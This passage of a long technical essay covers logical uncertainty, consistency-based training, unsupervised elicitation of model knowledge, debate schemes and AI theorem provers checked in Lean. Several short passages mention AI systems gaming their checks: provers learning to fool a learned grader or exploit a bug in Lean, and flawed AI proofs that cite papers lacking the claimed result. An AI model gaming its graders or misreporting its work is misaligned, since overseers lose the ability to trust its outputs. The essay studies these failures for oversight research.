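Step 1 rests on a proved property of logical inductors, but step 3 has a gap. If the agent never presses the button, the market's probability that it will press today approaches zero, and the guarantees barely constrain probabilities conditional on something so unlikely. An agent could keep these estimates accurate by occasionally acting at random, but then it would eventually press the button by accident. Demski thought the argument might extend to an agent with other things to do, as long as it cares enough about the button. Kosoy said she would be interested in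 a rigorous theorem, and Demski didn't supply one.

Demski also argued that if people value whatever they would endorse at the end of philosophical deliberation, their values may be computable only in the limit, because people keep revising their views and can't tell when they have finished. People might end up with a simpler, computable description of their values, but Demski saw no reason to assume so. He asked whether Kosoy was confident enough in finitism to rule out unbounded quantifiers in advance for an AI that has to learn what people want.

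This argument supports uncertainty about values more directly than it supports goals like the button. People could deliberate forever about how much to value, say, art against comfort over the next century. The right weights would then be computable only in the limit, even though the goal concerned only 100 years. An agent with such a goal could act on its current best estimate of the weights and would have no reason to wait forever.

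Kosoy found Demski's view somewhat appealing but could also imagine that human values are more or less fixed, and that philosophical deliberation is just a "show" people put on for strategic reasons. She was more confident about general theories of rationality than about any detailed claim about human values. If the best theory allowed only certain utility functions, she would first try to describe human values within those limits, while checking whether the theory could be extended.

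She said she would change her mind if a theory had all the advantages of infra-Bayesianism and also allowed a wider class of goals. Demski agreed that logical induction is not such a theory. He suspected that a broader theory contains both infra-Bayesianism and logical induction, perhaps a market with separate buying and selling prices, but he didn't know how to formulate it.

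## Logical consistency as a training signal

A designer can use logic to catch an agent's mistakes without building deduction into the agent. If a learner gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because they should sum to 1. Checking this doesn't require knowing whether the statement is true. In *Learning and logic*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, Paul Christiano proposed using such mistakes to train a learner.

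### Questions nobody can check

Christiano wanted a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers are too hard to check. In his toy example, a program f takes two inputs and outputs 0 or 1. The program is short but far too slow to run. Given x, the learner has to find a y for which f(x, y) = 1. If f were fast, the learner could try different values of y and get a reward for each success, much as AI systems do when a proof checker grades their proofs, but f is too slow to compute these rewards.

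One response is to program the rules of logic into the system and let it search for proofs. Christiano objected that logic is good for stating a problem but often bad for thinking about it. Someone who learns that X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z can picture the three on a line and read off every comparison, without storing each inequality as a sentence. A learner should be free to find representations like this itself. Hand-coded systems were also far behind machine learning, and they wouldn't improve automatically as learning methods did.

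Another response is to train the learner on sentences that are easy to check and then ask it about the hard ones. Christiano doubted this too, because nobody could tell whether what it had learned carried over to the hard ones. The same doubt applies to Demski's suggestion that an agent test its ways of reasoning on programs it can run and then use them on programs it can't. Training the learner on people's best guesses about hard sentences instead would only teach it to predict the guesses.

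### One learner hunts for another's mistakes

Christiano's scheme has two learners. The first, P, assigns a probability to any sentence. The second, A, challenges P by picking sentences whose probabilities it expects to conflict. The sentences have no "for every", but a variable stands for every object, so "x + 0 = x" is a claim about all numbers. A can use four checks:

1. For any φ and ψ, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ).
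2. If φ contains a variable x, and φ(t) is the result of putting a particular term t in its place, P(φ and φ(t)) = P(φ).
3. If φ and ψ are obviously equivalent, P(φ) = P(ψ).
4. If φ is something the system has observed to be true, P(φ) = 1.

According to Christiano, a P that passed every possible check would be coherent and would fit all the observations.

Suppose φ is "this program prints an even number" and ψ is "it prints a number above 1,000". P gives φ a probability of 0.7, "φ and ψ" 0.3, and "φ and not-ψ" 0.2. By the first check, the last two should add up to 0.7, but they add up to 0.5. The nearest consistent numbers are about 0.63, 0.37 and 0.26, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The total divergence is about 0.03, which P loses and A gains. A separate copy of P answers each question, so P can't adjust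 one answer to fit another and has to learn probabilities that agree in general.

If A used only the fourth check, this would be ordinary supervised learning, in which P learns only to agree with the observations. With the other checks, A can also, for example, force P to be right about the result of a long calculation by checking the calculation one step at a time.

A has much the same role as the traders in a logical inductor, but A learns where to look for mistakes, whereas the logical inductor has to run every trading strategy on a list.

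### Induction by binary search

None of the four checks involves mathematical induction. Suppose P assigns probability 0.99 to φ(0) and 0.99 to the claim that φ(n) implies φ(n + 1) for every n, but only 0.01 to φ(1,000,000). No single check exposes the problem, because deriving φ(1,000,000) takes a million steps.

A can find the weak point by repeatedly halving the range, starting with a question about φ(500,000). If P gives that sentence a probability above one half, the drop comes later, and otherwise it comes earlier. After 20 questions, A has two neighbouring numbers, with P's probability above one half at the first but not at the second. Suppose P gives 0.9 to φ(611,204) and 0.2 to φ(611,205). To be consistent, P must then give a probability of at least 0.7 to the first being true and the second false. But P also gives 0.99 to a rule that excludes this combination, so the combination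 can have a probability of at most 0.01. A few checks on these sentences will reveal the inconsistency.

P can make the mistake harder to punish by letting its confidence fall smoothly from 0.99 to 0.01. If A repeatedly halves the range and keeps the half with the larger drop, it can still find a gap between neighbours, but the gap may be only about one millionth. Christiano noted that this search shrinks the inconsistency, but thought a clever strategy could limit the reduction to at most linear.

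### Relevance, and reasons that are not proofs

Nothing in the scheme makes A ask about things that matter, and Christiano thought this problem would make the scheme useless unless someone solved it. P will always be inconsistent somewhere and A will always find an inconsistency, so training never finishes, and P becomes consistent only on the kinds of question A tends to ask. If we want to know whether φ is true, correcting P's mistakes about unrelated sentences doesn't help, however many we correct.

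Christiano suggested rewarding A more when the mistake concerns a sentence that is correlated with φ under P. He also suggested training a third function to estimate relevance, which would spread from φ to logically related sentences. He had no principled reason to expect either to work. Rewarding A for finding mistakes in short sentences would be simpler, but most short sentences are irrelevant too.

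The other problem is that the referee accepts only violations of the four checks. P can learn to use statistical patterns and analogies, as a logical inductor's traders can, but the game never penalises P for ignoring them. Christiano thought induction was probably a lucky exception, and that P could reject other true axioms without losing anything, even if it could tell they were true. People could train the referee to accept a wider range of arguments, but then A would have a reason to manipulate them. The referee would also have to weigh partial inconsistencies against each other, which logic doesn't require.

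*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a later two-player game that ties the questions to the problem. One player breaks the problem into smaller claims, and the other assigns each a probability. In an earlier version, the first player could choose claims of which exactly one was false, but neither player could feasibly find out which. In the new version, the second player only has to give probabilities that the first can't feasibly distinguish from the correct answers. This can still be difficult, because computing such probabilities can take time exponential in the number of claims in each round.

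### Looking for truth inside a model

Christiano's scheme was a sketch without experiments. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, put consistency to work on real language models. A model trained to imitate people may repeat a common mistake even if it has information that would correct it. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), tries to read that information from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes internally while processing a text. It needs no correct answers:

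1. Turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both texts. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from one and the average for all the "No" texts from the other, so that the word itself doesn't give the difference away.
3. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. Call its two outputs p and q.
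4. Adjust the probe to minimise (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)², averaged over all the questions.

The first term checks consistency, because the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should add up to 1. A probe could pass this check by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one output is close to 0. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the loss is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

Burns and colleagues describe the second term as the law of excluded middle, but the term is stricter than that law. A sensible agent can be certain that a remote digit of π is odd or even and still give each possibility a probability of 0.5. The CCS loss would be 0.25 for these probabilities and zero for a confident wrong answer. The method therefore suits questions that the model can answer, but it penalises reasonable logical uncertainty.

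On ten sets of questions, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 percent across five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. The averages leave out a sixth model, which had already been trained on most of the questions. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 82 percent. But the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so the researchers tried both and reported the better one.

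The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would pass its test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass it perfectly. For example, a probe could output p = 1 and q = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and p = 0 and q = 1 otherwise. The outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0. The proof doesn't show that a simple probe can compute every such feature or that training would find it, since that depends on what stands out in the activations.

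Experiments showed that the wrong feature often does stand out. Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and tested CCS on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to tell Banana from Shed instead. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Simple statistical methods without a consistency term behaved much like CCS, so the consistency term was probably not what made CCS work. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to stop such distractions from dominating the activations.

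### Forecasts that contradict each other

Forecasting allows a fairer test of whether consistency and accuracy are correlated, because the outcomes eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten checks for forecasts of real events. One requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

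They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster under a standard market rule. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its negation q, the profit is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is 0 when p + q = 1. For 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also off by 0.1, it is about 0.06, because the market rule penalizes errors more heavily when probabilities are near 0 or 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

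The Brier score measured accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Forecasters with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores, with overall correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. The check on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlation, at up to 0.92, but the negation check had a negative correlation on one set of questions. Some of the link probably reflects general ability, since scores on a general knowledge test also correlated with accuracy, at 0.38 and 0.55.

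Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and uses the trader's best bets to replace the answers with the nearest consistent ones. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. A forecaster that always answers 50 percent passes several of the checks but is useless. To stop a model from learning tricks like this, they suggest training an adversary to invent checks that the model will fail, which is the role Christiano gave to A. To select relevant questions, they had a language model rate 2,000 pairs and kept the 200 most closely related.

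### Why consistency alone adds little

De Finetti proved that making forecasts consistent always improves their accuracy somewhat: any inconsistent set of forecasts can be replaced by a consistent set with a lower total squared error, whatever happens. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how small the gain can be. A forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that a candidate will win by at least 1 percent of the vote, and a 50 percent chance that the candidate will win by at least 5 percent. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more likely. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45 percent for both.

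| Result of the election | Total squared error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate doesn't win by 1 percent | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Candidate wins by at least 1 but less than 5 percent | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Candidate wins by at least 5 percent | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The total always falls, but in two of the three cases it barely changes. A single forecast can also get worse, for example if 40 percent was right and it moves to 45 percent. The numbers alone aren't enough to tell which forecast to trust, so Yuan and colleagues also use the reasoning behind each forecast.

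The forecaster was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a search tool. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as its negation or a stricter version, and GPT-5.1 answered them all separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read the group of forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and gave new probabilities. Its training loss had three parts of about equal weight: the Brier score, the size of the inconsistencies, and the distance from the original forecasts. On 1,587 test questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3 percent and inconsistencies fell by 82 to 90 percent.

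Removing parts of the method showed where the accuracy came from.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "probabilities must add up to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the consistency part of the loss | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Nearest consistent numbers, no training | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

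The consistency loss made the forecasts much more consistent but no more accurate. Most of the accuracy came from reading the reasoning and training on real outcomes. Training on real outcomes also removed about half of the violations by itself, so improving accuracy seems to help consistency more than the reverse. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to forecast reduced its arbitrage violations by 15 percent overall, although the model got worse on negation.

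### Labels that predict each other

Another group of methods extends consistency from logical rules to a looser kind of fit. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has a language model label a set of claims as true or false and then trains the model on its own labels. It looks for labels with a high score:

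score = α × (how well the labels predict each other) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others. The number α sets the balance between the parts of the score. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, repairing any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

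The logical rules are simple. For example, two different answers to a sum can't both be right, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. For comparisons, these rules can't distinguish the correct labels from their exact reverse. Labels that rate lying as more harmless than honesty, and cheating on a test of computer code as more harmless than writing correct code, are still consistent. The preference for the correct version has to come from what the model learned in its original training.

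On three tasks, Llama 3 models trained this way came close to models trained on correct labels, or beat models trained on labels from paid workers.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (workers' labels) |

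Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did about as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

Logic played a minor part in this success. Without the logical rules, the best results were often just as good, but the search was more likely to collapse into giving every claim the same label, and it almost always did so on the task of choosing replies. Wen and colleagues credit most of the success to how well the labels predict each other. This also limits the method. When they defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance, because the rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems.

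Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the information comes from. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the joint probability that the model assigns to them, which it can compute by predicting each answer from the ones before. Searching for coherent answers therefore favors answers that the pretrained model can compress well. They prove that this preference gives the best guaranteed accuracy among methods of its kind when some correct labels are also available and the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the true answers. Their claim that it works without any labels is partly a conjecture. On this account, a false belief that is common in the training data can be as coherent as a true one.

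Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that the logical rules played a larger role. They made a model's direct answers consistent with each other, then trained the model on them. For instance, if the model accepted two different solutions to a sum, they kept only the one it was more confident about. On maths and on choosing replies, this alone nearly matched training on correct labels. A rule can therefore improve accuracy when it carries information from questions that are easy for the model to questions that are hard for it.

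On the misconceptions task, however, the rule leaked some of the answers by showing which replies shared the same correct label, so recognising one false reply could reveal the labels of others. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, its label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to 46 percent. With more than ten times as much training data, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 points, but the group's own simpler methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

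### When something else is more coherent than the truth

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, repeated self-labelling and related methods under less favourable conditions and found none reliable. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution out of two to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, almost all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

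The methods also had trouble when nearly all the examples had the same answer, as would happen in a search for rare attacks among ordinary computer commands. The exception was a probe trained only on easy labelled comparisons of numbers, the kind of training Christiano had doubted. It ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87 percent of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67 percent with an 8-billion-parameter model.

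In another test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. A good method would have been confident about the maths and unsure about the politics, but every method was about equally confident about both. The researchers could detect these failures because they had the correct answers, which wouldn't be available to someone using the same methods on questions too hard for people to check.

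## What AI systems that prove theorems show

A proof checker can accept or reject a formal proof even when the proof is too hard for people to check, and a designer can train a model on the results. Built-in deduction should help most in theorem proving, so the task is a good test of whether an agent needs any, which Demski and Kosoy debated. Some trained systems work inside a proof checker, while others prove theorems with no formal rules in their design.

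### A network that proposes formal steps

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in November 2025, writes proofs in Lean. A Lean proof starts from a goal, and each step, called a tactic, replaces a goal with simpler ones until none remain. One proof by an earlier prover from OpenAI reduced to showing that some number x makes f(x) differ from ax + b. The model proposed x = 0, and a standard arithmetic tactic completed the proof. The network had to generate the value 0 before Lean could confirm that it works.

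AlphaProof learned to propose such steps as follows:

1. The developers trained a network with about three billion parameters on text and code, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
2. A version of Google's language model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, in many versions each, which gave about 80 million statements. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a definite statement to prove or refute.
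3. AlphaProof attempted these statements. For each goal, the network suggested several tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof would need. A tree search adapted from AlphaZero followed up the most promising ones.
4. When Lean accepted a proof or a refutation, the network trained on the steps that had led to it. Every step cost a point, so short proofs earned the most.

Monitor's *DeepMind razvil umetno inteligenco, ki izvaja matematične dokaze* outlines another stage for the hardest problems, in which the system wrote easier, more general or similar variants of a problem and learned from trying to prove or refute them. This is close to the practice on imaginary cases that Demski wanted from an agent, although the designers set up the practice, as with AlphaZero.

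AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The three included the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

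Lean plays the same role in AlphaProof as the rules of chess do in AlphaZero. It determines which steps are legal and when the proof is finished, while only the network guides the choice among legal steps. Unlike a logical inductor, AlphaProof also chooses what to try next.

### Proofs in ordinary language

In July 2025 an experimental language model from OpenAI solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Asher (2025) noted on the Lean community's forum that the model had no internet access and used no tools, including Lean. It had about as much time as the students, though nobody outside OpenAI knew how much computing it did. The programmer Willison thought the lack of tools was the most notable thing about the result. The contest's official graders gave the same score to a version of Gemini that wrote its proofs in prose.

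OpenAI said little about the training except that it used general-purpose reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a method of this kind in more detail in November 2025. Experts graded prose proofs, and a language model learned to predict their grades and point out errors. DeepSeek then rewarded a second language model for writing proofs that this grader rated highly. To stop the grader from inventing errors, DeepSeek also trained a model to check the grader's criticisms. The resulting system also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. A learned grader can be wrong, so a prover may learn to write arguments that fool it, whereas AlphaProof could fool Lean only by finding a bug in it.

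| | AlphaProof | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Writes | Lean tactics | Ordinary prose |
| Training signal | Lean accepts a proof or refutation | Reinforcement learning, details unpublished |
| Search | Tree search over steps, then practice on variants | Long reasoning in text |
| Time | Up to three days for one problem | Nine hours for six problems |
| Who checked the answers | Lean | Three former medallists |
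| Score | 28 of 42 in 2024, with a geometry program | 35 of 42 in 2025 |

The scores come from different contests a year apart, so they don't show which design is better. The company Harmonic also solved five of the 2025 problems with a system that wrote its proofs in Lean. But the prose results do show that a system can prove hard theorems without built-in rules of proof.

AI systems that prove theorems were trained on an enormous number of arguments by people who already reasoned well, so they don't show that an agent would learn deduction from every kind of experience. An agent trained only on weather data, for example, might never learn proof by contradiction.

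By 2026, formal proof was often only the last step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an internal version of its model Astra worked on ten long-standing problems. The model found the arguments, using about $2,000 worth of computing at the company's prices. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model wrote Lean versions after that. On this account, Lean only checked arguments that the model had already found.

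### The logic inside Lean

A proof checker needs a logic of its own. Lean's core is largely constructive and treats proofs as programs. A small part of the software, called the kernel, checks that each program really is a proof of the statement it comes with. On top of this core, Lean has three standard axioms:

- **Propositional extensionality:** two statements that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other.
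- **Quotients:** related objects can count as equal, as ½ and 2/4 do when they stand for the same fraction.
- **Choice:** if there is at least one object of some kind, we may pick one, even without a method for finding it.

The law of excluded middle isn't on the list, because it follows from the three axioms by an argument due to Radu Diaconescu. For any statement P, the argument uses two properties that the numbers 0 and 1 might have. A number has property U if it is 0 or P is true, and property V if it is 1 or P is true.

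1. The number 0 has U and the number 1 has V, so the axiom of choice lets us pick a number u with property U and a number v with property V.
2. By the definitions, either P is true, or u is 0 and v is 1.
3. If P is true, both numbers have both properties. U and V are then the same property, and choice picks the same number for both. So if u and v differ, P is false.
4. Therefore either P is true, or u and v differ and P is false.

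Step 3 uses the other two axioms to show that U and V are the same property. So "P or not P" holds for every P, though the argument gives no way to find out whether P is true.

Most mathematicians who use Lean reason classically without worrying about it. Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, uses choice and the excluded middle freely. One large collection on Reservoir, Lean's index of packages, contains 129 formalisation projects and about 900,000 lines of code. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms, which include choice.

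The constructive core matters more to people who want to run what they write. If a function relies on choice to pick its output, a computer has no instructions to follow. In one example from a presentation by Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI system rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original for every file within a stated size limit. A "compressor" that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, so someone still has to check that the files get smaller.

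### The Riemann hypothesis

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it supplied. A machine-written draft in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean code.

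Nobody could check 17 million lines by reading them. The usual tests for a large AI-written proof are whether it passes Lean and a second checking tool, and whether it uses only the three standard axioms. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, pointed out that these tests can miss a formal statement that isn't the intended one, which Maynard also warned about, or an AI system's use of a bug in Lean.

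The checks in November 2026 addressed both worries. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared the theorem with the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib and found them identical. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems used only the three axioms.

Bugs are less of a danger if several checkers agree. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. According to the joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), these guarantees are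 relative to set theory. Anyone who relies on them must still assume that set theory is consistent.

The proof uses classical logic, but an intuitionist would have little reason to doubt the result. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that every whole number passes a finite check. In a version that Jeffrey Lagarias published in 2002, the divisors of n must never add up to more than

H + e^H × ln(H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

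For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.3. Results of Gödel and Friedman make it possible in principle to remove the axiom of choice and the excluded middle from a proof of such a claim. So the choice of logic affected how conveniently Alpöge and Claude could work, but probably not what they could prove.

A computer can also check a proof without anyone understanding why the statement is true. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*) that because the computer had accepted the proof, he would very probably be satisfied too, but that he didn't yet understand why the hypothesis is true. An agent that only needs to know whether it can rely on a statement doesn't need that understanding, but mathematicians do because they hope to use the ideas elsewhere.

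### The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions

On December 4, 2026, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to the conjecture, any smooth four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere can be smoothly deformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. The model found spaces for which this is impossible.

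The 177-page main paper distinguishes the spaces by the surfaces inside them, as MeteoWeb's *OpenAI scuote la matematica* (2026) explains. In the ordinary sphere, any collection of surfaces misses at least one point, so it fits inside a ball, where the theory reduces it to a multiple of the empty surface. The resulting quantity has dimension 1. The model's spaces contain doughnut-shaped surfaces, and each added parallel pair of these with opposite orientations gives something new, so the same quantity has infinite dimension. A smooth deformation would preserve the dimension, so none can turn the model's spaces into the ordinary sphere.

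The AI system did more than search through known methods. Ciprian Manolescu, a topologist at Stanford, had asked whether this kind of theory could detect such spaces. *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (72news.ru, 2026) reports him as saying that the proof contains new ideas and draws partly on his own work.

The Lean proof uses a different method from the main paper. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* reports that the proof rules out a smooth match with the ordinary sphere by counting solutions to certain equations from physics. The Lean proof shows that the conjecture is false, but doesn't cover the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many different exotic spheres. OpenAI warns that some of the results it hasn't formalised may contain problems.

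A similar gap had appeared after OpenAI's solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. In such cases, the checker's result supports the theorem but not the paper's argument, so anyone who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check it separately.

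### How often unchecked arguments are right

The best systematic evidence on prose proofs comes from a test of models publicly available in May 2026. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs, built by university teams, that called public models many times. Each system had up to 24 hours. Thirty experts graded the 39 solutions as they would papers for a journal, without knowing which system had written each one.

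For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only small repairs. For two more, the best attempt had a promising approach but needed substantial work. No system made real progress on the last, a geometry problem. One solution, to a problem about equations with random terms, used a new approach that impressed the referees. The systems did best when a problem resembled something already in the literature. Three systems solved a problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a related case, sometimes nearly line by line and without citing it.

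In flawed proofs, the systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and rush the hardest ones. Some solutions described a key claim as following from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. Mistakes are therefore hard to find, because the amount of detail doesn't show where the argument is weak. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's attempts at an earlier set of these problems, also reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

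Models have also produced purported proofs of false statements. In 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered problems from recent competitions to make their claims false, then asked models to prove them. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, accepted the false claim 29 percent of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the experiment shows why a prover must be able to recognize false statements as well as prove true ones. Training only on true statements doesn't reward a prover for detecting false ones. AlphaProof's training helped with this because it included mistranslated problems, which the system could often settle only by disproving them.

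A proof checker makes an unreliable prover far more useful. Suppose a model proves a theorem correctly in one attempt out of 100. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them have a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one correct proof, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, someone has to look for about five correct proofs among the 500. So an agent may not need deduction to come up with arguments, but it benefits from a mechanical way to test them, which can be a separate program.

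### Beliefs about what nobody has proved

Success at proving theorems is only indirect evidence that a system handles logical uncertainty well, because a prover that assigns poor probabilities can still do well if some of its attempts succeed.

AlphaProof's estimate of how many proof steps remain is something like a belief about an unproved statement. The estimate guides the search, but it isn't a probability that the statement is true. A true statement whose shortest proof has a million steps should get nearly as bad an estimate as a statement with no proof. A logical inductor could learn to assign the true statement a probability near 1.

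One can ask a language model how likely a conjecture is. To test whether its answers are calibrated, one could compare its probabilities with the results for statements that mathematicians settled after its training ended. Many usable results appeared in 2026. In October alone, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

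Such a test would have to include surprising results. The Riemann hypothesis turned out as nearly everyone expected, so a model that only reproduced mathematicians' opinions would have given it a high probability. The same model would probably have been wrong about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain problems in propositional logic take exponential time to solve. Computer scientists had long assumed it was true, but OpenAI's model disproved it in October. Even a model that was well calibrated on the test could be badly wrong about questions that remain open, because the test could include only settled ones.

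It is also unclear how far these abilities extend outside mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof doesn't generalise much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. One reason to take this seriously is that work in both fields can be graded easily and reliably, unlike most work elsewhere.

Even within mathematics, the systems are tested on proving statements they are given. An agent that reasons in order to act has to decide for itself which statements are worth proving, for example when it calculates the load on a bridge before crossing. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well a system does this.
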